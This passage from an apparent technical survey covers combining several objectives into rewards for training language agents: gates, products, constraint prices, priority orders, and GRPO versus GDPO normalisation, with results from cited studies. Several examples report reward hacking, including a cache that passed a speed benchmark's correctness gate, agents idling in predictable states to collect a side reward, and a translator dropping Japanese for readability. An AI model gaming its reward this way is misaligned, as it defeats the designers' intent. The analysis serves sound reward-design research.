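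The two cases call for different calculations. *Scalarised expected returns* averages each objective over many episodes and then applies the combining rule. *Expected scalarised returns* applies the rule to each episode and then averages the results. The order matters when the rule isn't a weighted sum. Suppose the rule takes the smaller of the two scores, and each policy earns its listed scores on every task:

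| Rule | Thorough | Quick | Middle | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, either order | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Smaller score, applied to the averages | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Smaller score, applied to each task | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

GRPO scores each rollout separately and trains the agent to raise the average score, so a formula in the scoring program works like the last row. A designer who wants every task balanced can use the smaller of the two scores as the reward, which makes the middle policy the best one. A monthly target is harder to reward, because no single rollout shows whether the agent is meeting it.

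Hayes and colleagues warn that many reinforcement-learning methods can't handle a non-linear rule for combining each episode's scores. Those methods split the total reward into what the agent has just earned and what it can expect later, and a rule such as taking the smaller of two scores doesn't split that way. Scoring the rollout once at the end avoids the problem but gives every step the same credit.

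### Gates and products

Suppose a reward gives 1 for a correct result plus up to 0.5 for using less of the budget. On a hard task, a long attempt uses the whole budget and succeeds 30 percent of the time, so it earns 0.3 on average. Giving up immediately earns 0.5. An agent trained on this reward learns to give up on such tasks.

A gated reward pays one component only if another has reached a set level:

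reward = correct + correct × 0.5 × economy

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. The long attempt still earns 0.3, but giving up now earns 0. Efficiency affects how correct rollouts rank against each other, but it can't raise a wrong rollout above a correct one.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, use a gate to train a model that can question a simulated user. A correct answer earns a base score S. If the model asked questions on the way, a correct answer also earns S × E × H, where H is a judge model's rating of the questions' helpfulness, from 0 to 1. E falls with the number of questions n:

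E = (maximum questions − n) ÷ (maximum questions − 1)

With a maximum of five questions, E is 1 for one question, 0.5 for three and 0 for five. One fully helpful question before a correct answer brings the total to 2S, and three bring it to 1.5S. Because of the gate, questions before a wrong answer earn nothing, however many or pleasant they are. However, a correct answer without questions earns only S. Chen and colleagues expect the reward to favour direct answers when the request is clear, but it does so only if the judge rates needless questions zero. At a rating of 0.3, one needless question still raises the total to 1.3S.

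A gate also gives every failed task the same score. Failing after 3 tool calls earns the same as failing after 300, and admitting the failure earns the same as hiding it. The agent therefore has an incentive to continue with nearly hopeless tasks. If 200 more calls would raise the chance of success from 0 to 1 percent, making them has an expected reward of at least 0.01, while stopping earns nothing. A handover credit of 0.2 outside the gate gives the agent a reason to stop. If the designer puts that credit inside the gate, a handover that leaves the task unfinished earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to escalate.

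Multiplying the components makes each one a gate on the others. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, scores each code-optimisation step as c × v, where c is 1 if the program's outputs are correct and v is 1 if it runs faster than a reference solution. Code that fails either test scores zero. When the factors can take values between 0 and 1, improving one adds more to the product if the other is high. For example, raising economy by 0.1 adds 0.09 when accuracy is 0.9, but only 0.02 when accuracy is 0.2. Multiplying also favours balance, so the middle policy scores about 0.2, while the thorough and quick policies both score 0.

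A gate blocks only the failures that its test detects. In an early version of the benchmark, a cache that returned stored outputs for repeated inputs made one encryption function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The cached outputs were correct, so they passed the correctness gate. Zeng and colleagues now change the inputs on every timed call.

Designers can also gate success on cost. The reward in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the quality of the answer by 1 if the agent stayed within its budget and by 0 otherwise. An excellent answer therefore gets zero reward if the agent overspends by one cent, and an agent within its budget has no incentive to spend less.

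### Constraints

A shop's managers may not know how much weight to give to interrupting staff, but they may know that their staff can deal with one case in ten. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer use that figure directly, by maximising average completion while limiting interruptions to at most 10 percent of tasks. The designer can cap errors in the same way.

The standard method turns the cap into a price. Each rollout earns its completion score minus λ for an interruption, where λ is called the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of rollouts, the training program updates it:

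new λ = max(0, λ + η × (observed rate − cap))

The step size η sets how fast the penalty λ changes. Suppose λ is 0.5, η is 2, and the agent interrupted someone on 18 percent of the tasks in the last batch. The new penalty is 0.5 + 2 × (0.18 − 0.10) = 0.66. If a person's help always leads to completion, asking was worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and is now worth 0.34. The agent should therefore ask only when its chance of finishing alone is below 34 percent, down from 50 percent. If the interruption rate then drops to 6 percent, the penalty falls to 0.58. If the rate stays below the 10 percent cap for long enough, the penalty reaches zero.

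The designer picks a cap in familiar units, and training finds the weight, λ. If λ settles at 0.58, raising the cap by one percentage point would raise completion by about 0.58 points, which the shop can compare with the cost of more staff. When there are several caps, each has its own weight. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) applies constrained learning to web agents, combining request budgets, accumulated delay and failures in one problem.

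An agent can meet a cap on its average error rate while making many errors on one type of case. If 90 percent of refunds are small and 10 percent are large, an agent that makes no errors on small refunds and gets a fifth of the large ones wrong still meets a 2 percent cap. The designer can prevent this by setting a separate cap for large refunds. If the agent cannot meet a cap, λ keeps rising until the penalty outweighs every other part of the reward.

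The method also shares the limit of weighted sums, because the reward is a weighted sum at any moment. Suppose the designer wants the highest accuracy with an economy score of at least 0.45. The thorough policy earns more reward when the weight on economy is below 1, and the quick policy earns more when it is above 1. The weight moves back and forth around 1, and the best average result is a mixture of 55 percent thorough and 45 percent quick. The mixture meets the economy minimum with an average accuracy of 0.55, but again no single task is handled in a balanced way.

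Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tested learned penalty weights on language agents. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing Python over many turns, and on BabyAI, a text-based grid world. The agent could see its total and remaining budget at every turn. They learned a separate weight for each budget so that the agent couldn't make up for exceeding tight budgets by staying well under generous ones. For each reward, they measured how often the agent succeeded within budget. The table shows how far this rate fell below that of the best reward at the same budget, averaged over eight experiments.

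| Reward | What happens when the agent overspends | Average shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Loses a learned price of up to 0.5, plus up to 0.5 for the size of the overspend | 2.92 |
| Gate | Earns 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | Earns −1, even if the task succeeds | 6.00 |
| Rate | Loses a learned price of up to 1 | 7.46 |

A learned penalty alone did worse than a plain gate. Combining it with a penalty based on the size of the overspend gave the best results, but the lead over the gate was small and all the methods shared one random seed in each setting. Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often. It ranks a failure within budget above any success over budget, and Lamb and colleagues suggest that this makes agents hesitate near the limit and miss some successes.

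### Priority orders

In a lexicographic order, the designer ranks the objectives and compares policies on the most important one first. The next objective is used only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. This suits cases where no gain on a lower-ranked objective can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one, such as when a shorter answer can't make up for a wrong one.

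A strict priority order that ranks accuracy above cost leads to over-verification. Two policies almost never have exactly the same average accuracy, so cost would almost never count, and the agent should spend any amount of money to raise its accuracy from 99.0 to 99.1 percent. A threshold fixes this. If accuracy counts only up to 98 percent, the agent should reach that level and then reduce cost, much as it would under a constraint.

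Designers sometimes approximate a priority order by giving the lower-priority objective a small weight. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives search agents up to 1 for the answer and up to 0.25 for progress in finding evidence, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. A partly correct answer can still outrank a better one. For example, an answer worth 0.6 with full progress totals 0.85 and beats an answer worth 0.8 with no progress. The order can also fail when rewards are averaged over many rollouts. A policy that is fully right 90 percent of the time and earns no progress reward averages 0.9, while one that is fully right 70 percent of the time and always earns the full progress reward averages 0.95, so training would favour the less accurate policy.

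*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) enforces a priority order without encoding it in a single reward. The method first trains a specialist model for each objective or for a few related ones. A student model then attempts a problem, and a program checks the attempt against the objectives in order of priority. The specialist for the first failed objective teaches the student on that attempt by giving its own probabilities for each token. If the attempt passes every check, the student is left unchanged. A further step removes any part of a specialist's correction that conflicts with the specialists for higher priorities.

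They tested this on competition mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter model from Cohere. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement each method kept when there were two specialists. Zero means the resulting model was no better than the starting model, and 100 percent means it was as good as the best specialist.

| Method | Accuracy gain kept | Conciseness gain kept |
|---|---|---|
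| Weighted sum, equal weights | −458% | 356% |
| Weighted sum, correctness weighted 25 to 1 | −32% | 91% |
| Other rewards gated on correctness | 70% | 49% |
| Priority order | 103% | 47% |

The percentages exaggerate the differences, because the specialist's entire accuracy gain was about 3 points, from 71.1 to 74.4 percent. Even so, equal weighting failed badly. The model cut its average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and its accuracy fell to 55.9 percent. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the priority order, because the priority method learns from specialists and the weighted sums don't. But a version that assigned the same specialists at random kept only 30 percent of the accuracy gain, which suggests that the order itself matters.

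With four specialists and five ranked objectives, the priority method kept about 90 percent of the gains in accuracy and correct reasoning. The student's scores for verifying its work and for efficient reasoning, which ranked third and fourth, ended slightly below those of the starting model. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can leave later objectives with too little training. An agent might barely learn to escalate if its designer ranks escalation last. These results come from single answers to mathematics problems, not from tasks involving tools or customers.

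### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation measures how far a result falls short of an ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps only the largest:

penalty = the largest of wᵢ × (idealᵢ − rᵢ)

Training then minimises this penalty. With an ideal of (1, 1) and both weights at 1, the thorough and quick policies each have a penalty of 1 and the middle policy has 0.55, so the middle policy wins. This is the smaller-score rule in another form. The weights still let the designer express a preference. If accuracy has a weight of 2, the middle policy's penalty rises to 1.1 and the thorough policy, still at 1, wins. If the ideal is better than anything the agent can achieve, each policy on the front, including those in concave regions, wins under some set of weights.

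The rule is useful when no objective may lag far behind. But only the worst objective counts, so (0.45, 0.9) scores no better than (0.45, 0.45). Designers often add a small weighted sum to reward improvements in the other objectives. As with the smaller score, the result depends on whether the rule applies to averages or to single tasks. When it applies to averages, alternating between thorough and quick has a penalty of 0.5 and beats the middle policy.

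### Whether one number is enough

All of this assumes that a designer can eventually reduce the objectives to one number. Researchers disagree about whether that is always possible. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, goes further and proposes that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a kitchen robot would need perception, memory and language to maximise cleanliness. The paper treats methods with several objectives as special cases, and argues that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

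Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations miss the concave parts of the Pareto front and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. They also argue that methods for lists of rewards are more general, because a single reward is a list with one entry. They add that an agent which has learned about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its goals change, because it has information that the total alone doesn't provide.

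The objection about concave regions is correct for weighted sums, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The smaller score is also one number, and it selects the middle policy. The objection about priority orders goes deeper, and formal work explains why. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove that a reward for each step can express a designer's preferences exactly when those preferences meet five conditions:

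1. *Completeness*: the designer can rank any two outcomes or call them equally good.
2. *Transitivity*: the rankings contain no cycles.
3. *Independence*: if A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.
4. *Continuity*: for a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as desirable as the middling one.
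5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, the discount for that step.

The first four conditions come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history, as it can when an agent gets one score for a complete rollout. The fifth is necessary when each step's reward depends only on that step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly shows that an ordinary sum of step rewards is enough only under a further additivity condition. Otherwise, the designer also needs a signal that multiplies later rewards.

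A strict priority order violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose accuracy ranks strictly above efficiency, and there are three possible outcomes: a correct answer after 2 tool calls, a correct answer after 20, and a wrong answer. A gamble between the first and third outcomes is worse than a certain correct answer after 20 calls if it carries any chance of the wrong answer, and better if it carries none. No gamble is exactly as good as the middle outcome, so no single reward number can represent the order through its expected value.

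Bowling and colleagues show that a cap on an average can break both independence and continuity. The shop's 10 percent cap on interruptions is an example. Suppose one refund policy never asks a person for help and completes 80 percent of cases, while another asks in 16 percent of cases and completes 95 percent. If the agent handles only refunds, the cap rules out the second policy. But if half the agent's work is address changes, which it completes without asking, the second policy interrupts someone in only 8 percent of all cases. It then meets the cap and becomes the better choice, although nothing about refunds has changed.

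Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) add in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the completeness condition excludes values a designer considers incomparable, such as happiness and justice, and that the independence condition excludes some attitudes to risk. They recommend that designers keep using rewards but know what these conditions rule out.

The proof establishes which preferences a reward can express, but not which reward a designer should write or whether the claim about intelligence in *Reward is enough* is true, a question Bowling and colleagues set aside. Hayes and colleagues make a practical case for keeping the components separate even when one number would do. Suppose a robot breaks a vase. If its owner learns that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5 percent, the owner can say whether the estimate or the priority was wrong.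 Learning only that the alternative scored 3.451 lower would explain little.

The result about caps means that the multiplier the shop's training found for one mix of refunds and address changes doesn't hold interruptions to 10 percent under another mix.

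## Why changing a weight often fails to change behaviour as intended

The thresholds for acting, checking and escalating assume an agent that maximises its reward. However, GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation before it updates the model. This step can cancel a weight's effect, so halving a penalty may not change the trained agent's behaviour.

### When a weight cancels out

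In the group of four correct refunds, the rewards were 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, and the rollout with repeated checks had an advantage of −1.73. If the designer decides that repeated checks matter less and cuts the deduction from 0.2 to 0.02, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. The last reward is now ten times closer to the mean, but the standard deviation is also ten times smaller, so the rollout's advantage is still −1.73.

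The weight does count when the rollouts differ in other ways. In the group that also contained a handover and a failure, the same cut shrinks the gap between the two correct refunds' advantages from about 0.5 to 0.04. The size of a penalty therefore matters on tasks with varied results, and hardly at all on tasks where the agent always succeeds or always fails. (The same division can erase a larger penalty for wrong answers, if a group contains only right and wrong ones.)

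Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, measured how much damage this can do. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, in up to 50 steps. Success earned a reward of 10, and Wang added a small reward for predicting what the agent would see next. When every attempt at a task failed, this side reward was almost the only thing that varied, so the division scaled it up to full size. At weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agents ended with a success rate of 1 percent or less. They had learned to stay where everything was predictable until they ran out of steps. The 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 49.5 percent of the time without the side reward, and 51.6 percent when Wang kept the side reward and removed only the division.

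However, removing the division can slow learning. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that GRPO learns faster with the division under certain conditions, and finds the largest benefit in the middle of training on mathematics problems. But *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by a small spread also amplifies the noise in an update.

### Information lost when scores are added first

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes a second problem. For example, two groups might each contain two rollouts, scored 0 or 1 on each of two objectives. In the first group, one rollout meets neither objective and the other meets one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In the second group, one rollout meets neither and the other meets both, so the totals are 0 and 2.

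If two rollouts have total rewards of 0 and 1, each is 0.5 from the mean. Liu and colleagues divide this distance by the sample standard deviation, 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the distance and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. The update therefore reinforces a rollout that met two objectives just as strongly as one that met only one.

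Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each objective separately before adding them. In the second group, each objective's normalised values are −0.71 and +0.71, so the sums are −1.41 and +1.41.

| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

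Subtracting the mean without dividing would also separate these two groups, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1, but it would still give the same advantage to any two rollouts in a group that have the same total. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that GRPO has this property for both graded and yes-or-no scores.

Whether that counts as a loss depends on the weights. If they correctly reflect what each objective is worth, two rollouts with the same total are equally good, and the optimiser should treat them alike. The complaint is justified when the designer picked the weights without working out what they imply.

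### How GDPO computes an advantage

GDPO has four steps:

1. For each component, subtract its mean in the group and divide by its standard deviation in the group.
2. Multiply each result by that component's weight.
3. Add the results for each rollout.
4. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of tasks, and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds components. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge.

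Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a hard task, and the reward gives 1 for a correct result and 1 for staying within budget. The table uses the same standard deviation as the earlier refund examples and leaves out the batch step.

| Rollout | Total | GRPO advantage | Correctness, normalised | Budget, normalised | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, over budget | 1 | +0.58 | +1.73 | −1 | +0.73 |
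| Wrong, within budget | 1 | +0.58 | −0.58 | +1 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, within budget | 1 | +0.58 | −0.58 | +1 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, over budget | 0 | −1.73 | −0.58 | −1 | −1.58 |

GRPO reinforces the first three rollouts equally. GDPO reinforces the correct one more, because fewer rollouts in this group are correct than efficient, and a rarer success lies further from the group mean for that objective.

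GDPO doesn't recover every distinction between rollouts that GRPO loses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one objective and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The normalised scores for the two objectives are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for every rollout, as under GRPO. The paper suggests that GDPO would give these rollouts non-zero advantages, but only the separate scores are non-zero.

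GDPO also cannot learn from a reward component that gives every rollout the same score. If every rollout meets the budget, tripling the weight on the budget changes nothing under either method.

### A weight no longer states an exchange rate

Under GRPO with a plain weighted sum of rewards, the rewards with a larger spread dominate the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove this in *MO-GRPO* and simulate two unrelated, equally weighted rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. By their formula, the first has a correlation of about 0.2 with the advantage and the second about 0.98. They also trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with separate rewards for accuracy and readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters eventually produced simple English with no Japanese characters, and scored 0.99 for readability. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026)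 reports a milder form of the effect in speech synthesis, where the reward with the larger spread had more influence on training.

Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, which came before GDPO, also normalises each reward separately. In the translation task, a judge model preferred the resulting Llama translations to the untrained model's 69 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues also prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number before normalisation does not change how the method ranks outputs. They present this as a convenience, because nobody has to match the rewards' scales by hand, but it also means that a designer who has expressed every component in money loses that common scale.

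Suppose three rollouts make no needless checks and the fourth makes one. After normalisation, the fourth scores −1.73 on this component, and it would score the same if it had made ten.

The exchange rate between components then changes from group to group. The refund reward penalises a wrong refund as much as 80 checks. Suppose the designer keeps that ratio in GDPO's weights and trains with 16 rollouts per task. If half the refunds are wrong and half the rollouts include one check, the ratio is still 80. If only one refund in 16 is wrong and half the rollouts still include a check, the error lies further from the mean and counts as much as 165 checks. If half the refunds are wrong but only one rollout includes a check, an error counts as much as 39 checks.

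GRPO keeps the ratio at 80 in all three groups because it divides the total by a single number. This is a reason to prefer GRPO's sum if the designer trusts the weights. A designer who only wants every component to have some influence has a reason to prefer GDPO.

### Tests on tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question, and ran each comparison five times. One reward component scored the output format as 0 or 1, and the other scored how well the tool's name and parameters matched a reference, from −3 to 3. The table shows average results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

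| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's lead is consistent but small. No model got more than 5 percent of the multi-turn tasks right, so the test provides little evidence about how agents perform on long tasks.

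The model trained without dividing by the spread never learned the format, but in Wang's experiment removing the division fixed the agent's behaviour. The same effect can explain both results. When rollouts score about the same on the main objective, the division enlarges whatever small reward component still varies. This helps if that component is a format the model needs to learn, but does harm if it is a side reward the agent can collect without doing the task.

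In the mathematics experiment, the second reward component was 1 if the answer stayed within 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise. This is simpler than the penalties for token and tool use that developers apply to coding agents, but it creates the same conflict between efficiency and accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The table shows results on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition.

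| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On AIME, both methods made the models' answers much shorter and less accurate, but GDPO reduced accuracy less. On easier tests, the two methods had similar accuracy, with GRPO slightly ahead in some cases, such as the 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark. When the smallest model was trained with GRPO, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps, while under GDPO it kept rising.

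In a third experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 programming problems. When the reward had two components, tests passed and length, the model trained with GDPO passed more tests than the one trained with GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. They then added a third component for code that runs without errors. The GDPO model still produced fewer crashes and fewer overlong answers than the GRPO model, but its lead in tests passed disappeared, and its pass rate fell below its two-component level on all four benchmarks. Adding an objective can therefore worsen performance on an existing one even if the existing objective's weight stays the same.

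### Lowering the weight on length

Weighting length equally with correctness had reduced accuracy, so Liu and colleagues tried lower length weights on the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and set the length weight to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. They then repeated the sweep with a gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers. Each cell shows accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of answers over the limit.

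| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without the gate, halving the weight on length barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Cutting the weight to 0.25 had a visible effect, but at least 95 percent of answers still stayed within the limit, compared with 14 percent before training. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two in accuracy may be due to chance.

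Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty. A model can shorten any answer, but it can't always make an answer correct, so it learns the easier objective first. Their training curves fit this account. The length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness fell during the same period before recovering. Lowering the weight on length changes what the model learns first only if the reduction is large enough to offset the difference in difficulty.

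Another explanation is that changing the weight may barely change which behaviour earns the most reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and staying within the limit earns w, a long answer is worthwhile only when the extra length raises the chance of being right by more than w. This is impossible at a weight of 1. At 0.5 the extra length has to add more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 more than 25. Few problems are likely to gain that much. Before training, the model usually exceeded the limit on AIME, yet it was only about 2 points more accurate than the GDPO model that almost never did. Even an ideal agent might therefore behave nearly the same at 1, 0.75 and 0.5. This calculation is exact for a summed reward but only approximate for GDPO, and it doesn't explain why correctness fell early in training, so both explanations may be partly right.

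Changing a weight does change behaviour smoothly in some tasks. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used GDPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to turn digital music files into short programs that play the same music. One reward component measured how closely the program's output matched the original notes, and the other measured how readable the code was. Raising the weight on readability made the code more readable but the match worse. The paper settled on a weight of 0.5 because higher weights reduced accuracy too much. Both components were graded scores, whereas the length limit was all or nothing. A graded score can keep varying between rollouts long after most of them would have passed a fixed limit, which may be why changing the weight still affected behaviour.

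### The effect of gating length on correctness

With equal weights, adding the gate raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, and the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. The untrained model scored 55.4 percent and exceeded the length limit about seven times as often as the gated GDPO model. Under GRPO, the gate raised accuracy less, from 50.2 to 53.3 percent, and overlong answers rose to 29.2 percent. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the gate added 1.6 points of accuracy under GDPO and none under GRPO.

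The gate changes when a long answer is worthwhile. With the gate, a short correct answer earns 1 + w, a long correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A long answer therefore has a higher expected reward when it multiplies the chance of being right by more than 1 + w. If extra length raises that chance from 10 to 25 percent on a hard problem, the long answer is better at every weight in the sweep. Without the gate, the same 15-point gain would not justify a long answer at any of them. Gating therefore lets the model use more tokens on hard problems while still rewarding brevity on easy ones.

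Liu and colleagues conclude that weights behave more predictably once the gate is in place, but their results show this only for the direction of the effect, not its size. Every cut in the weight produced more overlong answers on AIME, under both methods. Under GDPO, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 raised the share of overlong answers by almost 20 percentage points, while lowering it further to 0.25 added less than one. The extra length did not improve accuracy. A designer who tested only two neighbouring weights could therefore conclude that the agent is very sensitive to the weight or barely sensitive to it, depending on the pair.

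### Independent tests and successors

Other researchers have had mixed results with GDPO. Ye and colleagues, at Apple, used it to train image-captioning models with separate rewards for correctness, coverage and fluency, and report that it did better than GRPO. They also gave the fluency reward only when a caption was close in length to a reference.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO and GRPO on code generation with seven reward components and four model sizes. At 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the two methods' average scores on four benchmarks differed by less than 0.2 points. At 7 billion, GDPO scored 48.9 percent, while GRPO scored 47.3 percent, slightly below the untrained model's 47.6 percent.

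Hu and colleagues' method scored highest at every size, reaching 51.5 percent at 7 billion parameters. It keeps GRPO's weighted total and changes only the number that GRPO divides by. The new number takes account of correlations between components so that those with large scales don't dominate. For any one task, the update differs from GRPO's only in size, not direction. Like GRPO, the method therefore treats rollouts with equal totals alike, yet it beat GDPO. If the result holds up, how strongly each task counts in the update may matter more than the distinctions GDPO preserves. However, Hu and colleagues were testing their own method, and other teams have yet to repeat the comparison.

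Normalising each component has worked less well for multi-turn agents. In Wang's household tasks, a version of GDPO that limited the side reward's influence avoided collapse, but its success rates were 27.9 and 32.1 percent, compared with an average of 44.1 percent for agents trained without the side reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports four attempts at a similar method on a search agent whose reward covered accuracy, support from sources, cost, redundancy and number of actions. None did better than a sum gated on correctness. Verma argues that the components' separate signals partly cancelled because the components moved together, as an agent that searches thoroughly tends to support its answers better but also to spend more. This evidence is weak because some runs crashed and the method was Verma's own variant, not NVIDIA's.

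Adding correlated components can also count the same behaviour twice. For example, GDPO normalises and adds a score for passing tests and a score for running without errors, although the first already includes much of the second. Hu and colleagues describe a successor, RDPO, that removes such overlap before adding the scores. *SAW* (2026) instead adjusts the weights during training, using each reward's spread relative to its mean. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting objectives still interfere with each other's updates. It proposes combining policies instead.

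*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, points out that under GDPO a rollout that violates a safety rule can still receive a positive advantage if it scores well enough on the other rewards. Withholding those rewards after a violation stops them from offsetting it, but the rollout can still get an advantage of zero if every other rollout in its group also broke the rule.

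## Charging for tokens, tools and time, and the effect on checking

A reward that scores only the outcome does not penalize checks for the time or tokens they use. Suppose a coding agent passes the hidden tests on 70 percent of its attempts, and one more test run before it stops would raise that to 71 percent. Attempts with the extra run earn slightly more reward on average, so training makes the run more likely, whether it takes two seconds or twenty minutes. Training also reinforces a run that never finds anything when the rollout succeeds. Only the cap on a rollout's length and the risk that a check introduces an error discourage checking.

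A designer can correct this by penalizing the agent for using tokens, tool calls or time. But the penalty applies to useful checks as well as useless ones, so the designer first needs to know how common each kind is.

### How much checking is wasted

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, measured how much a reasoning model writes after it has solved a problem. They ran a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 16 times on each of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. After every reasoning step, they had the model give a provisional answer, then measured its confidence and the probability it gave to the correct answer. Once both were close to 1, they counted the problem as solved and all later tokens as checking.

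On attempts that ended correctly, the model used an average of 4,354 tokens for solving and 1,511 for checking. In 8.1 percent of the wrong attempts, or about 4 percent of all attempts, the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. When Wu and colleagues stopped the model as soon as it had solved a problem, accuracy rose from 46.0 to 48.4 percent. Average length fell by only 6 percent, because the attempts that never found the answer were by far the longest.

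Checking in this sense can never help, because it begins only once the model has the right answer. If a model doubts a wrong answer, rechecks it and finds the right one, that work counts as solving. The figures therefore measure how much a model writes after it could safely have stopped, but since the model doesn't know when it is right, they aren't evidence that it should check less overall.

Training on outcomes alone didn't eliminate the habit of checking, and its effect on the amount of checking varied by method. One standard method, DAPO, raised checking from 1,511 to 1,787 tokens, while another, Reinforce++-Baseline, lowered it to 1,313. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning teaches models to reflect without teaching them when reflection is necessary.

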